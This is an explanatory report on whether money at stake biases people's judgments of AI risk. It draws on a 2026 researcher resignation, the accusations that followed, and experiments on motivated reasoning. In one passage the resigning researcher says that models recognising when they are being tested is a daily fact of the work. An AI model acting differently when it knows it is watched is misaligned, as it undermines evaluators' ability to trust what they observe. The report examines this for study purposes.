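# Do economic stakes bias judgments about AI risk on all sides?

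## What counts as a stake, and what counts as bias?

Many people who judge how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is also stand to gain or lose money depending on the answer. Engineers at AI companies own shares in their employers, safety researchers live on grants from donors who worry about AI, and translators and programmers may lose work to it. A *stake* is income, wealth, a job or funding that depends on how AI develops or on what other people believe about it. A *risk judgment* is a stated belief about AI's harms, such as a probability, a forecast, a ranking of worries or a view on whether companies deserve trust. Someone has a *conflict of interest* if their stake could make a professional judgment less accurate, whether or not it does. How often it does is a question for research, but in public arguments about AI, people mostly raise this possibility to discredit an opponent.

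### A resignation and two accusations

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that he left two months before his equity (his share in the company) would have vested, or become his outright. By Coxon's account, vesting at Anthropic takes six months and he had worked there for four, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and a rival of Anthropic.

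David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs President Trump's science council, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Sacks had already blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he and his podcast co-hosts now suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop". Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, directly charged that allies of Anthropic financially back the organizations that put out the warnings. In a memo obtained by Curi and Caputo (2026) for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, a Trump political adviser wrote that effective altruism had built an "AI-doom pipeline". Effective altruism is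 a movement that uses evidence to decide where money and time do the most good, and its donors have funded much AI safety work.

AI safety advocates and their allies made the same charge against their accusers. Tyler Johnston, who writes for an AI industry watchdog, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the industry's political advocacy. Sacks himself has endorsed a midterm election operation of more than $100 million against candidates who favor tougher regulation, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). Johnston concedes that safety groups are also well funded and that several of the loudest critics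 have no known industry ties.

Both sets of facts about money can be true, and neither bears on whether Coxon is right about AI. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it cannot refute the claim. Curi and Caputo quote a donor with money in an AI company who dismisses what effective altruists say about AI safety, and the donor's stake cannot refute that view either.

### Three groups, and which way their stakes pull

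Workers whose jobs AI threatens have the most ordinary stake, which is their wages and the value of skills they spent years learning. They gain from anything that slows the adoption of AI or compensates them for it. A worker's wages may be most of their household's income, but that worker's opinion has almost no influence on whether the job survives.

AI company employees with equity can have very large sums at stake. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Outsiders' beliefs matter more to this group than to the others, because the value of a share depends on what buyers think it is worth. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that observers expected to set a record.

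Researchers who work on money from funders concerned about AI safety depend on those funders for salaries, projects and often careers. The best-known of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its interests lie on more than one side. Scribner notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) that it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The AI developer Ben Goertzel points out in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic.

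Employees don't always have an incentive to play danger down, nor do the other two groups always have an incentive to play it up.

| Who has the stake | Why it may pay to stress danger | Why it may pay to play danger down |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with equity | A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and strict rules may shut out smaller rivals | Regulation or public alarm could slow sales and lower the company's value |
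| Researcher on safety funders' money | Alarm keeps money flowing to the field | A company may give access to its models and staff only to researchers it finds agreeable |
| Worker whose job AI threatens | Alarm builds support for rules that slow AI's adoption | If AI is useless, an employer has no reason to replace anyone with it |

People argue most about the top row. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called their own models dangerous, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the companies might gain new capital before their listings and a role in writing the rules. Alexander thinks issuing warnings for such reasons would be an absurd business strategy. Trump, from the opposite side, also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. The warnings have certainly hurt Anthropic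 by helping to make it a target for the White House when its investors wanted calm. Nobody has added up the gains and losses, so we don't know whether holding equity gives people more reason to overstate the risk or to understate it.

If equity explains both an employee's denial of AI risk and an employee's warnings about it, then it fits anything an employee says, and the explanation has no content. A usable hypothesis has to specify the direction of the bias in advance, and preferably the circumstances too. It might predict, for example, that employees will sound more alarmed just before their company goes public, or less alarmed while a legislature is debating a bill that would bind their employer.

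It also has to name the kind of risk. Extinction, job loss, misuse by criminals or armies, and the trustworthiness of companies are separate subjects, and a stake may affect judgments about one but not the others. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of *existential risk* (the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future) makes present dangers such as military AI a lower priority, which suits Silicon Valley. If Shoker is right, an equity holder could exaggerate the risk of extinction and understate the risk of military use in the same interview. A worker who fears losing a job has an obvious stake in forecasts about jobs but hardly any in forecasts about extinction. A single scale of "worry" would not capture Coxon's views, because he thinks AI may kill everyone but told Mills that he had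 not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

### Four explanations for the same pattern

If people with a certain stake hold a certain belief more often than others, at least four processes could produce the link.

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, while sincerely believing the result. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can do this only as far as they can find respectable-looking reasons, and such reasons are readily available at AI companies. Coxon described what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. In a comment on the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee reported that colleagues defend their work by saying someone else would do it anyway. Another commenter worried that people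 at so many different companies each think their own would use power better than whichever company replaced it. They cannot all work for the most responsible company, but some of them may be right, and loyalty or ignorance of rivals would produce the same belief even in people without equity. Better evidence of bias would be a belief that people also hold in private and that changes when their stake changes but the facts do not.

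*Strategic misreporting* is saying something other than what one believes in order to gain from it. Paid promotion is the clearest setting for it. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a Model Republic investigation from November 2026, Philip Dowdell identified over 80 influencers on X who had likely taken money to promote a series of articles. Most of the articles favored the AI industry, some attacked "AI doomers", and only three urged caution. The marketing firm that appears to have run the campaigns pays by the click or sign-up, whatever the influencer believes, so readers can infer almost nothing about an influencer's beliefs from these posts. Some of the influencers may well agree with everything they posted. To show misreporting, one needs evidence that what people say when they stand to gain differs from what they say or do when they don't, whether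 in private messages, in anonymous surveys, in bets with their own money, or after the payments stop.

Coxon's lost equity is evidence of this type and makes it hard to argue that he was talking up Anthropic's shares. He could still benefit in other ways. Goertzel observes that Coxon hopes to move into public advocacy about AI, where a famous resignation helps, but still grants that the fear "seems heartfelt".

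In *selection*, people who already hold a belief choose a job or field that then gives them a stake in it. Employers can select too. In the forum post's toy model, an action has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and people's estimates of that chance vary at random. A company that hires only people with low estimates ends up with a staff who honestly think the action is fine, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. The OpenAI employee called selective hiring "very real" and said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, while those who join and care a lot often leave from stress. This is one insider's guess, but researchers could measure such selection by asking people for their views before they apply and again after they leave.

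Both camps in the Coxon affair cite dates as evidence of selection. Goertzel argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist world before he worked at any AI company. He cites a 2021 fellowship at a London institution that had reportedly taken effective altruist money, and a 2022 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation of about $20,000, though he warns that the exact figure is hard to confirm. To Goertzel, this shows that the story of a programmer alarmed by his own work is misleading. Alexander uses the same kind of fact as a defense. He points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger of superintelligent AI in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, so he cannot have invented the worry to sell shares in either. Both arguments are sound in that an early date shows the stake did not create the belief, but the date doesn't show whether the stake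 later kept someone from giving the belief up.

The last explanation is *better or different information*. People with stakes are often closer to the technology, and they may believe what they do because of what they have seen. Coxon said that models which recognize when someone is testing them are now "just a daily fact" of the work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still works there, so he is an insider with a stake who stresses the danger. But working inside a company does not guarantee a fuller view. The forum post describes how three teams at a firm could each hold one of three facts, so that no one sees the risk they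 add up to, though the OpenAI employee doubted that this explains much so far. Researchers could test the information explanation by showing outsiders without a stake what the insiders saw. If the outsiders' estimates move to match the insiders', information explains the difference.

Several of these processes can operate in one person. In Coxon's case, the dates suggest selection, his account of daily work suggests information, and the forfeited shares are evidence against misreporting on Anthropic's behalf.

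### Bias, and why a gap does not reveal it

In this report, a stake *biases* a person's judgment when it makes the judgment differ systematically from what the same person would conclude from the same evidence without the stake. Errors that would cancel out over many judgments don't count. The evidence includes whatever the person could readily have found, because people can also protect a belief they like by not looking for evidence against it.

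Under this definition, motivated reasoning and strategic misreporting are both bias. Misreporting counts because a risk judgment is a stated belief, and the statement has shifted even if the speaker privately knows better. Selection and information involve no bias in any individual, but a group formed by selection can still mislead a reader who assumes it represents informed opinion as a whole. Bias also differs from error, since a biased forecaster may turn out to be right and a person with nothing at stake may be badly wrong.

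The comparison in the definition is between a person and the same person without the stake, whereas most of the available data compare one group with another. Take invented numbers: employees with equity put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% on average, and safety researchers put it at 25%. The gap of 20 percentage points breaks down as

gap = (difference there would be without stakes) + (researchers' bias − employees' bias).

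The 20-point gap between the employees and the researchers isn't enough to work out how much stakes have biased each group, or how much the groups would differ without them. Perhaps everyone would say 25% without stakes, and equity has pulled the employees down by 20 points. Perhaps everyone would say 5%, and grants have pulled the researchers up. Both groups could be biased by 10 points in opposite directions. Or perhaps neither is biased, and they read different evidence or held different views before they took their jobs. Agreement wouldn't rule out bias either, because equal biases in the same direction would not create a gap.

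The same arithmetic limits one of Alexander's arguments. He points out that AI experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. This is good evidence that company shares don't cause the concern, but it does not show that the outsiders are unbiased, since academics have grants and reputations to think about. Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who says he is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. A reader may suspect that LeCun is not worried because of his company, but people who are not worried about AI are also more likely to start AI companies.

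To isolate bias, a study has to vary the stake while the person and the evidence stay the same, ideally by assigning stakes at random. Coxon's view did not soften when he resigned and his stake in Anthropic fell to nothing, but this doesn't test whether the stake affected his view, because he gave up the equity on account of what he already believed.

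## Does a financial stake change what people sincerely believe?

A financial stake can change what people sincerely believe, though sometimes only slightly, and money is only part of the reason. It would be hard to test this for AI by giving people shares in AI companies at random and then asking them how dangerous AI is. The best evidence comes from similar experiments that psychologists and economists have run with lawsuits, investments and loans. Evidence from real occupations is harder to interpret than these experiments, and research on political attitudes gives good reason to think that self-interest matters less than most people suppose.

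### How people come to believe what suits them

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of experiments and proposed an explanation of how a wish becomes a belief. People try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would persuade a neutral observer. The bias enters when they search their memory for facts and rules that favor that conclusion. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

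In one set of experiments, students who were led to see introversion as desirable recalled more of their own introverted behavior, and recalled it faster, than students who were led to see extraversion as desirable. The effect was limited, though, since extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to prefer.

People also apply stricter standards of proof to unwelcome evidence. Kunda and a colleague gave participants a detailed description of a medical study. In one version caffeine made a serious disease progress faster, and in the other it slowed the disease. Heavy caffeine users who read the first version, and light users who read the second, found the study less convincing and listed fewer strengths in its methods. They still rated the strong parts of the methods above the weak parts, so their judgments were biased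 even though they had read closely.

Wanting a conclusion to be true can even lead people to a better argument. In a standard puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and most people ignore how rare green cabs are when they judge whether the witness is right. When two researchers asked participants to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, the participants took that rarity into account. They were right to do so, and they did it because it helped their client or, as Kunda allows, because the role made them think harder.

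Kunda's review also suggests that strategic misreporting can turn into sincere belief. In a 1959 experiment, researchers induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. They later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a starting attitude of about −0.45. Later work found that such shifts occur when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, which threatens their view of themselves as decent and sensible. An employee who publicly defends a company's product for long enough may come to believe the defense.

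### Two sides of the same lawsuit

The best-known experiments on stakes and belief use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a traffic accident. Two participants, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of case material, and each knows the other has read them. They have 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees added every 5 minutes. If they fail, a real judge's decision applies. Before negotiating, each guesses the judge's award, which was $30,560, and earns a reward for a close guess.

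In the 1995 version, described for students in Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), each $10,000 in the settlement was worth $1 to participants, and a guess within $5,000 of the award earned another $1. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the material and others only afterwards. The timing matters because people who don't yet know their side cannot read in its favor. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached agreement less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from this line of work that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, which fits Kunda's account.

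Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, repeated the lawsuit experiment with 98 MBA students, whose course grades depended on the outcome. Plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $21,783 higher than those of the defendants they faced, a gap equal to about 70% of the true award. Among other pairs, who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who made no list.

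The researchers assigned the sides at random, and both sides had the same information, so neither selection nor unequal information can explain the gap. Participants also had a reason to report their guesses honestly, since misreporting would have lost them part of their reward. But the gap alone doesn't show which side was biased.

The effect may also be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment under tighter laboratory control. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments explained the whole effect. But the effect was so much smaller than in the original that a Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success because the direction and the mechanism matched.

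In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman compared people's public statements with their private beliefs. Participants in roles such as auditor estimated what a company was worth. Those affiliated with an interested party shifted their valuations toward that party's interest, even in private estimates for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their public and private figures were consistent, which suggests that they believed their own biased valuations.

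Arguing for one side may bias what people sincerely believe even when they have no money at stake. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 law students in a classroom exercise, a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case. The students were randomly assigned to be counsel for the government, counsel for the accused, or justices. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win the real case. More than 50% of the government's counsel predicted a government win, compared with fewer than 20% of the accused's counsel, and the justices fell in between. The students had nothing to gain from either outcome, and most had spent 40 minutes or less in their role.

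Spamann avoids calling this bias "motivated reasoning" because, as Engel and Glöckner (2012) pointed out in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, it persists after people give up the role, and with it any motive to distort their view. A better explanation may be that people adjust their reading of each piece of evidence until everything fits one coherent story, and then keep that story. If so, some of the $21,783 gap between plaintiffs and defendants comes from having looked at the case from one side, and would have appeared without any reward for winning.

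Checking whether AI company employees change their minds after they leave and sell their shares could fail to detect bias. If the habit of arguing one side outlasts the financial stake, former employees could go on judging AI as they did when they worked there. The same holds for a researcher who moves from a safety group to a job with no connection to its funders.

*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty et al., 2010) studied practicing lawyers' predictions for their own cases. According to Spamann, these predictions also leaned toward the lawyer's own side. But lawyers can choose which side to work for, and this kind of selection affects nearly all the data on people in real jobs.

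### When somebody else bears the loss

Unlike the lawsuit experiments, which compare different people, *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2021) compared the same people under different stakes. In each round, the 286 participants, recruited in Berlin, saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, which was too short to count them. An investment would succeed if most of the dots were red and fail if most were blue. Participants stated how likely they thought success was, then decided how much of €8 to invest.

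A successful investment always earned the investor 75% of the amount invested. In the baseline condition, investors bore the whole loss if the investment failed. In another condition, they lost 25% of the amount invested and an anonymous partner lost the other 75%. The evidence was equally strong in both conditions because each investor saw grids with the same numbers of red dots, arranged in different patterns.

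When a partner bore most of the loss, the same people rated success about 4 percentage points more likely. They also invested about 13 percentage points more of their money. Most of that increase is what anyone would expect when the potential loss shrinks, but the researchers estimated how much came from the change in belief. Across the conditions in which others bore losses, stated beliefs rose by 3.7 points, and each extra point of confidence raised investment by about 1.1 points:

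- effect through beliefs: 3.7 × 1.1 ≈ 4 points
- direct effect of the incentive: about 8 points

Changed beliefs therefore account for roughly a third of the extra investment.

In later sessions, the researchers added a condition in which investors again lost only 25%, but nobody else lost anything. Investors had the same personal incentives as when a partner bore the rest of the loss, yet their beliefs hardly moved from the baseline (an estimated 0.6 points, give or take about 2). Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that investors grew optimistic so they could keep seeing themselves as decent people, and that the prospect of gain had no detectable effect by itself. Participants also invested more when a partner could lose money than when nobody else could, but this reversed once they knew the exact odds and so had no room to fool themselves.

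Employees at AI companies can be in much the same position as an investor with a partner, since they share in the profits while the public bears much of the risk. If the result carries over, employees who feel responsible for a dangerous product should understate its danger, and do so more than outside shareholders with equally large holdings, who can more easily see themselves as bystanders. This prediction, which concerns responsibility as much as equity, can be tested.

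Safety researchers are rarely in the investor's position, but their self-image may depend on the danger being real. Kunda describes two experiments in which people who had put a lot of effort into preparing for a test, or expected to, thought it more likely that they would have to take it. Someone who has spent ten years preparing for an AI catastrophe could overestimate its probability in the same way. Nobody in those experiments had a grant at stake, so the results support a worry about commitment to a cause more than one about funding.

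### Choosing not to know

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied how people avoid unwelcome evidence. About 2,500 online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and had to allocate a real $10,000 loan. They could choose whether to see an AI's prediction of which borrower was more likely to default and, in many conditions, whether to see an explanation of that prediction. The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or gender.

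Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, reports that people with the repayment bonus were more likely to ask for the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports a difference of about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to checking the AI for fairness. The difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. These participants objected to learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory, not to extra reading.

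When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants acting as loan officers were 7.4 points more likely to shift toward splitting the money equally. Chan also let other participants fine the loan officers, and their fines were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out.

In Chan's experiment, the bonus changed which information people looked at, but not by changing what they thought about the AI's accuracy. This is therefore weaker evidence about belief than the lawsuit or dot studies. It still counts as bias under the definition used here, because the bonus led people to avoid evidence that was a click away. But most of the avoidance had other causes. About 80% of participants looked at the predictions and only about 45% looked at the explanations, a much larger difference than the one the bonus made. In a second experiment with no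 fairness question, people failed to see how useful an explanation could be. They were willing to pay 25.6% less for it after receiving private information that made it more useful. A manager at an AI company who doesn't commission a safety test may be avoiding bad news, or may not realize how much could be learned from it.

### Mortgage bankers, central bankers and Google employees

Laboratory stakes are tiny, and students play their roles for an hour or two. People in real occupations have far more to gain and far more time to talk themselves into a belief, but they weren't assigned their jobs at random, so their beliefs may have influenced which jobs they took.

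Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own, which affects what salary is fair, and both gave self-serving answers. Autor's lecture notes raise the obvious objections that the negotiators may have answered strategically and that some third factor could explain the pattern.

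In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong avoided the problem of strategic answers by examining people's personal home purchases and sales. They compared mid-level managers in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages into investments, which collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, with lawyers and stock analysts who had no professional connection to housing. If the securitization managers had privately seen the crash coming, they should have sold their homes or put off buying between 2004 and 2006. On average they did neither, and some groups bought aggressively.

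These managers apparently believed in the housing market enough to stake their own savings on it. This is good evidence against the popular theory that they knowingly sold bad products, but it doesn't establish that their bonuses caused the belief. People already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgage finance, and colleagues who read the same reports and talk every day can make the same mistake without a financial incentive.

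Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third firm in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). Employees bet on questions such as whether a project would meet its deadline. Google's traders were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for Google, but this bias shrank over time as experienced traders bet against it. Despite the bias, the markets were more accurate than the firms' expert forecasts, with up to 25% less squared error. So employees with a stake in the outcome can forecast well, at least on questions that are settled soon and where others profit from correcting their errors.

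Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková, Elisabeth Kempf and Ľuboš Pástor studied a case closer to AI safety research, in which experts evaluate their own employer's work. In *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), they compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, the large-scale purchase of bonds by central banks to stimulate the economy. Researchers at central banks found larger effects on output and inflation than academics did. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards. Their survey found that bank managers were substantially involved in producing the research. Motivated reasoning could explain the difference, but so could managers holding back unwelcome results, or central bankers' better knowledge of their own policies. Industry-funded drug trials present medical researchers with a similar puzzle.

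### Why self-interest may explain less than it seems to

Survey evidence suggests that stakes shape beliefs less than participants in the AI debate assume. *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), a review by David Sears and Carolyn Funk, found that material interests usually predict Americans' views on policy weakly or not at all. Party loyalty, ideology and long-held values predict them much better. The exceptions are cases in which the stake is large and clear, such as homeowners' support for cuts in property tax.

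An equity grant worth millions could well be such an exception, but the average office worker's stake in AI regulation is neither large nor clear. Sears and Funk also dealt mainly with what people want from government, and a person can support a policy that costs them money while still misjudging the facts in their own favor. Still, their review covers ordinary citizens with real stakes, so it should lower anyone's starting estimate of how much self-interest explains.

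Most people initially overestimate how much a financial stake changes what others believe. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would donate blood with or without payment, and what they thought their peers would do. Payment affected the students' own willingness much less than they expected it to affect their peers'. People also overestimated how much others' views of a policy depended on whether it benefited their group. When David Sacks and AI safety advocates each attribute the other camp's beliefs to money, they are making the same type of inference that Miller and Ratner's participants got wrong. Both could still be right, but the fact that the explanation comes to mind easily is not evidence for it.

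Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that much of the standard evidence for motivated reasoning could instead come from different prior beliefs. People with different politics usually start with different opinions about the facts, and it can be reasonable to doubt a study whose result seems unlikely.

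Suppose two people read that a test has found a dangerous ability in an AI model. Both think there is an 80% chance that the test is sound, in which case it is always right, and a 20% chance that it is broken, in which case it reports danger half the time. Before the result, the first person gave the model a 5% chance of having the ability, and the second gave it 60%. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability, each should now think that the test is sound with probability

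- first person: (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%
- second person: (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 83%

The first person now thinks the test is probably broken, and the second trusts it slightly more than before. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, and neither wants a particular result, though to an observer the first seems to be making excuses. If the first works at an AI company and the second at a safety organization, a survey of their opinions about the test would look just like evidence that stakes bias judgment.

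Critics had raised an older form of this objection since the 1970s, and Kunda designed a study to address it. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but consumption made no difference among men, who presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine as women. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. Random assignment answers the objection more completely, because people randomly assigned to be plaintiffs or defendants have the same prior beliefs on average. The objection is therefore weak against the experiments on lawsuits and dots but very strong against comparisons between occupations, which make up most of the evidence about AI.

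### Paying for accuracy, and seeing the bias only in others

If people really believe their biased judgments, paying them to be accurate should not help much, and in these experiments it didn't. The MBA students earned money or grade points for a good guess, and the plaintiffs and defendants still disagreed by more than $20,000. The Berlin researchers paid for accuracy only in the later sessions, using a proper scoring rule (a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe). They detected no difference between the beliefs people reported with and without payment.

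However, the payments were small. Berlin participants could earn at most €6 for accurate beliefs, compared with average total earnings of €38. A larger prize might do more, but it would also have to come early enough. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their judgments to others think more carefully and make fewer errors, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. AI experts have usually spent years absorbing evidence by the time someone offers to score their forecasts. An incentive at that point could discourage misreporting without undoing the selective reading that formed the belief.

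Warnings do little either. Spamann reminded half the students in two semesters that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. This had no detectable effect on their predictions. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, people who learned about the self-serving bias before negotiating expected it in their opponent but thought themselves immune. By 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross had named this the *bias blind spot*, after finding that people rated themselves less susceptible to a range of biases than the average American.

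The blind spot follows from Kunda's mechanism. The bias works by leading people to construct plausible arguments, so when they check their own reasoning for bias, plausible arguments are what they find. When they judge an opponent, they see that person's conclusion and salary. So if an Anthropic employee sincerely reports that equity plays no part in their views, we learn very little about whether it does, and the same applies to a grantee's report about a funder. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case worked much better than any warning, perhaps because it makes people recall facts that a one-sided search leaves out.

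### From lawsuits to AI catastrophe

A financial stake should influence estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe more easily than estimates of a judge's award. Someone can look up the award, whereas the probability is vague, concerns events that may be decades away, and will probably never be checked against an outcome.

The dot experiment offers some direct evidence that ambiguity leaves room for bias. When 280 of the 400 dots were red, an obvious majority, investors gave the investment an average chance of 90.3% if they bore the whole loss and 90.6% if a partner bore most of it. With 210 red dots, where the evidence was ambiguous, the averages were 48% and 59%. The pattern is uneven, since the two averages were almost equal with 201 red dots. Vague words also leave room for bias. In a study that Kunda cites, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits that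 are open to interpretation, but this tendency weakened when they had to use a specific definition. "Catastrophe" and "loss of control" are also open to interpretation. An employee could count only outcomes that their company is sure to prevent, while a safety researcher could count anything that reduces human influence.

Knowing more about a question may not reduce this bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome leaned further toward their own side when they had more background information and a more complex problem. This fits Kunda's account, since more evidence gives people more material for whatever case they want to build. The literature on AI risk is now so large that a well-read person can assemble a respectable argument for almost any estimate of the risk.

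Google's traders lost some of their optimism because questions resolved and better forecasters took the other side. Forecasts about extinction get no similar correction. Nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by next year, get answered, so any effect of stakes should be weaker there. If employees with equity and outsiders agreed on short-term questions but differed on distant ones, that would be consistent with bias. It would also be consistent with different prior beliefs, since those would last longest where there is least evidence to correct them.

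The experiments don't show how large the effect would be in judgments about AI risk. A shift of 4 points in a judgment that averages about 45% has no obvious equivalent for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. The Berlin participants had €8 to invest, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had $2 million at risk when he left OpenAI. A larger sum might cause more bias, or it might make people more suspicious of their own motives. An AI catastrophe would also harm the people estimating its risk, whereas participants in the laboratory weren't harmed by a partner's loss. Almost everyone has a reason to hope that the danger is small, whatever their job, and comparing groups would not reveal that shared bias.

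The most convincing field test, whether mortgage bankers sold their own houses, is also the hardest to repeat for AI. A banker who doubted the housing market could protect their savings by selling. An AI company employee who expects human extinction gains little by selling shares, except the chance to spend the money sooner, because cash and shares would be equally worthless afterwards. An employee who keeps their shares may therefore be confident that AI is safe, or may expect extinction and see no way to profit from being right.

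## Do workers whose jobs AI threatens judge it differently?

It is harder to give up a job than to sell a share, and people often value their jobs for more than the pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) asked workers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income they would accept to quit. A fifth refused even 120% of their current salary. If stakes bias sincere belief, people with this much to lose should rate AI as more dangerous than other people do, or as worse at their work.

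This is hard to test because a "threatened worker" can be someone who has already lost work to AI, someone in an occupation whose tasks AI can do, or someone who feels at risk. These groups overlap less than one might expect, and most studies measure only one of them.

### Displaced, exposed and worried workers

Few employed people say that AI has already cost them a job. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, surveyed 1,250 employed American adults in the summer of 2026. His Fortune article *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement. The survey did not include anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

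Whether laid-off workers blame AI seems to depend heavily on the question they are asked. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports Gallup data in which only 1% cited AI or automation as the main reason. Yet *AI layoffs shatter trust in corporate leadership* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that over half suspected AI was the secret reason they lost their jobs. Workers often have to guess why an employer let them go, and those who already distrust AI are probably quicker to blame it. If a survey found that displaced workers were hostile to AI, their hostility might have come before the layoff.

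*Exposure* describes an occupation, whatever the people in it think. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had raters judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Their most widely used score is

exposure = (share of tasks the model could speed up alone) + ½ × (share it could speed up only with extra software)

If a model alone could halve the time for 30% of a job's tasks, and could do so for another 40% with extra software, the job scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built another common score from human abilities. They rated how closely AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to each ability, and then how much each occupation relies on that ability.

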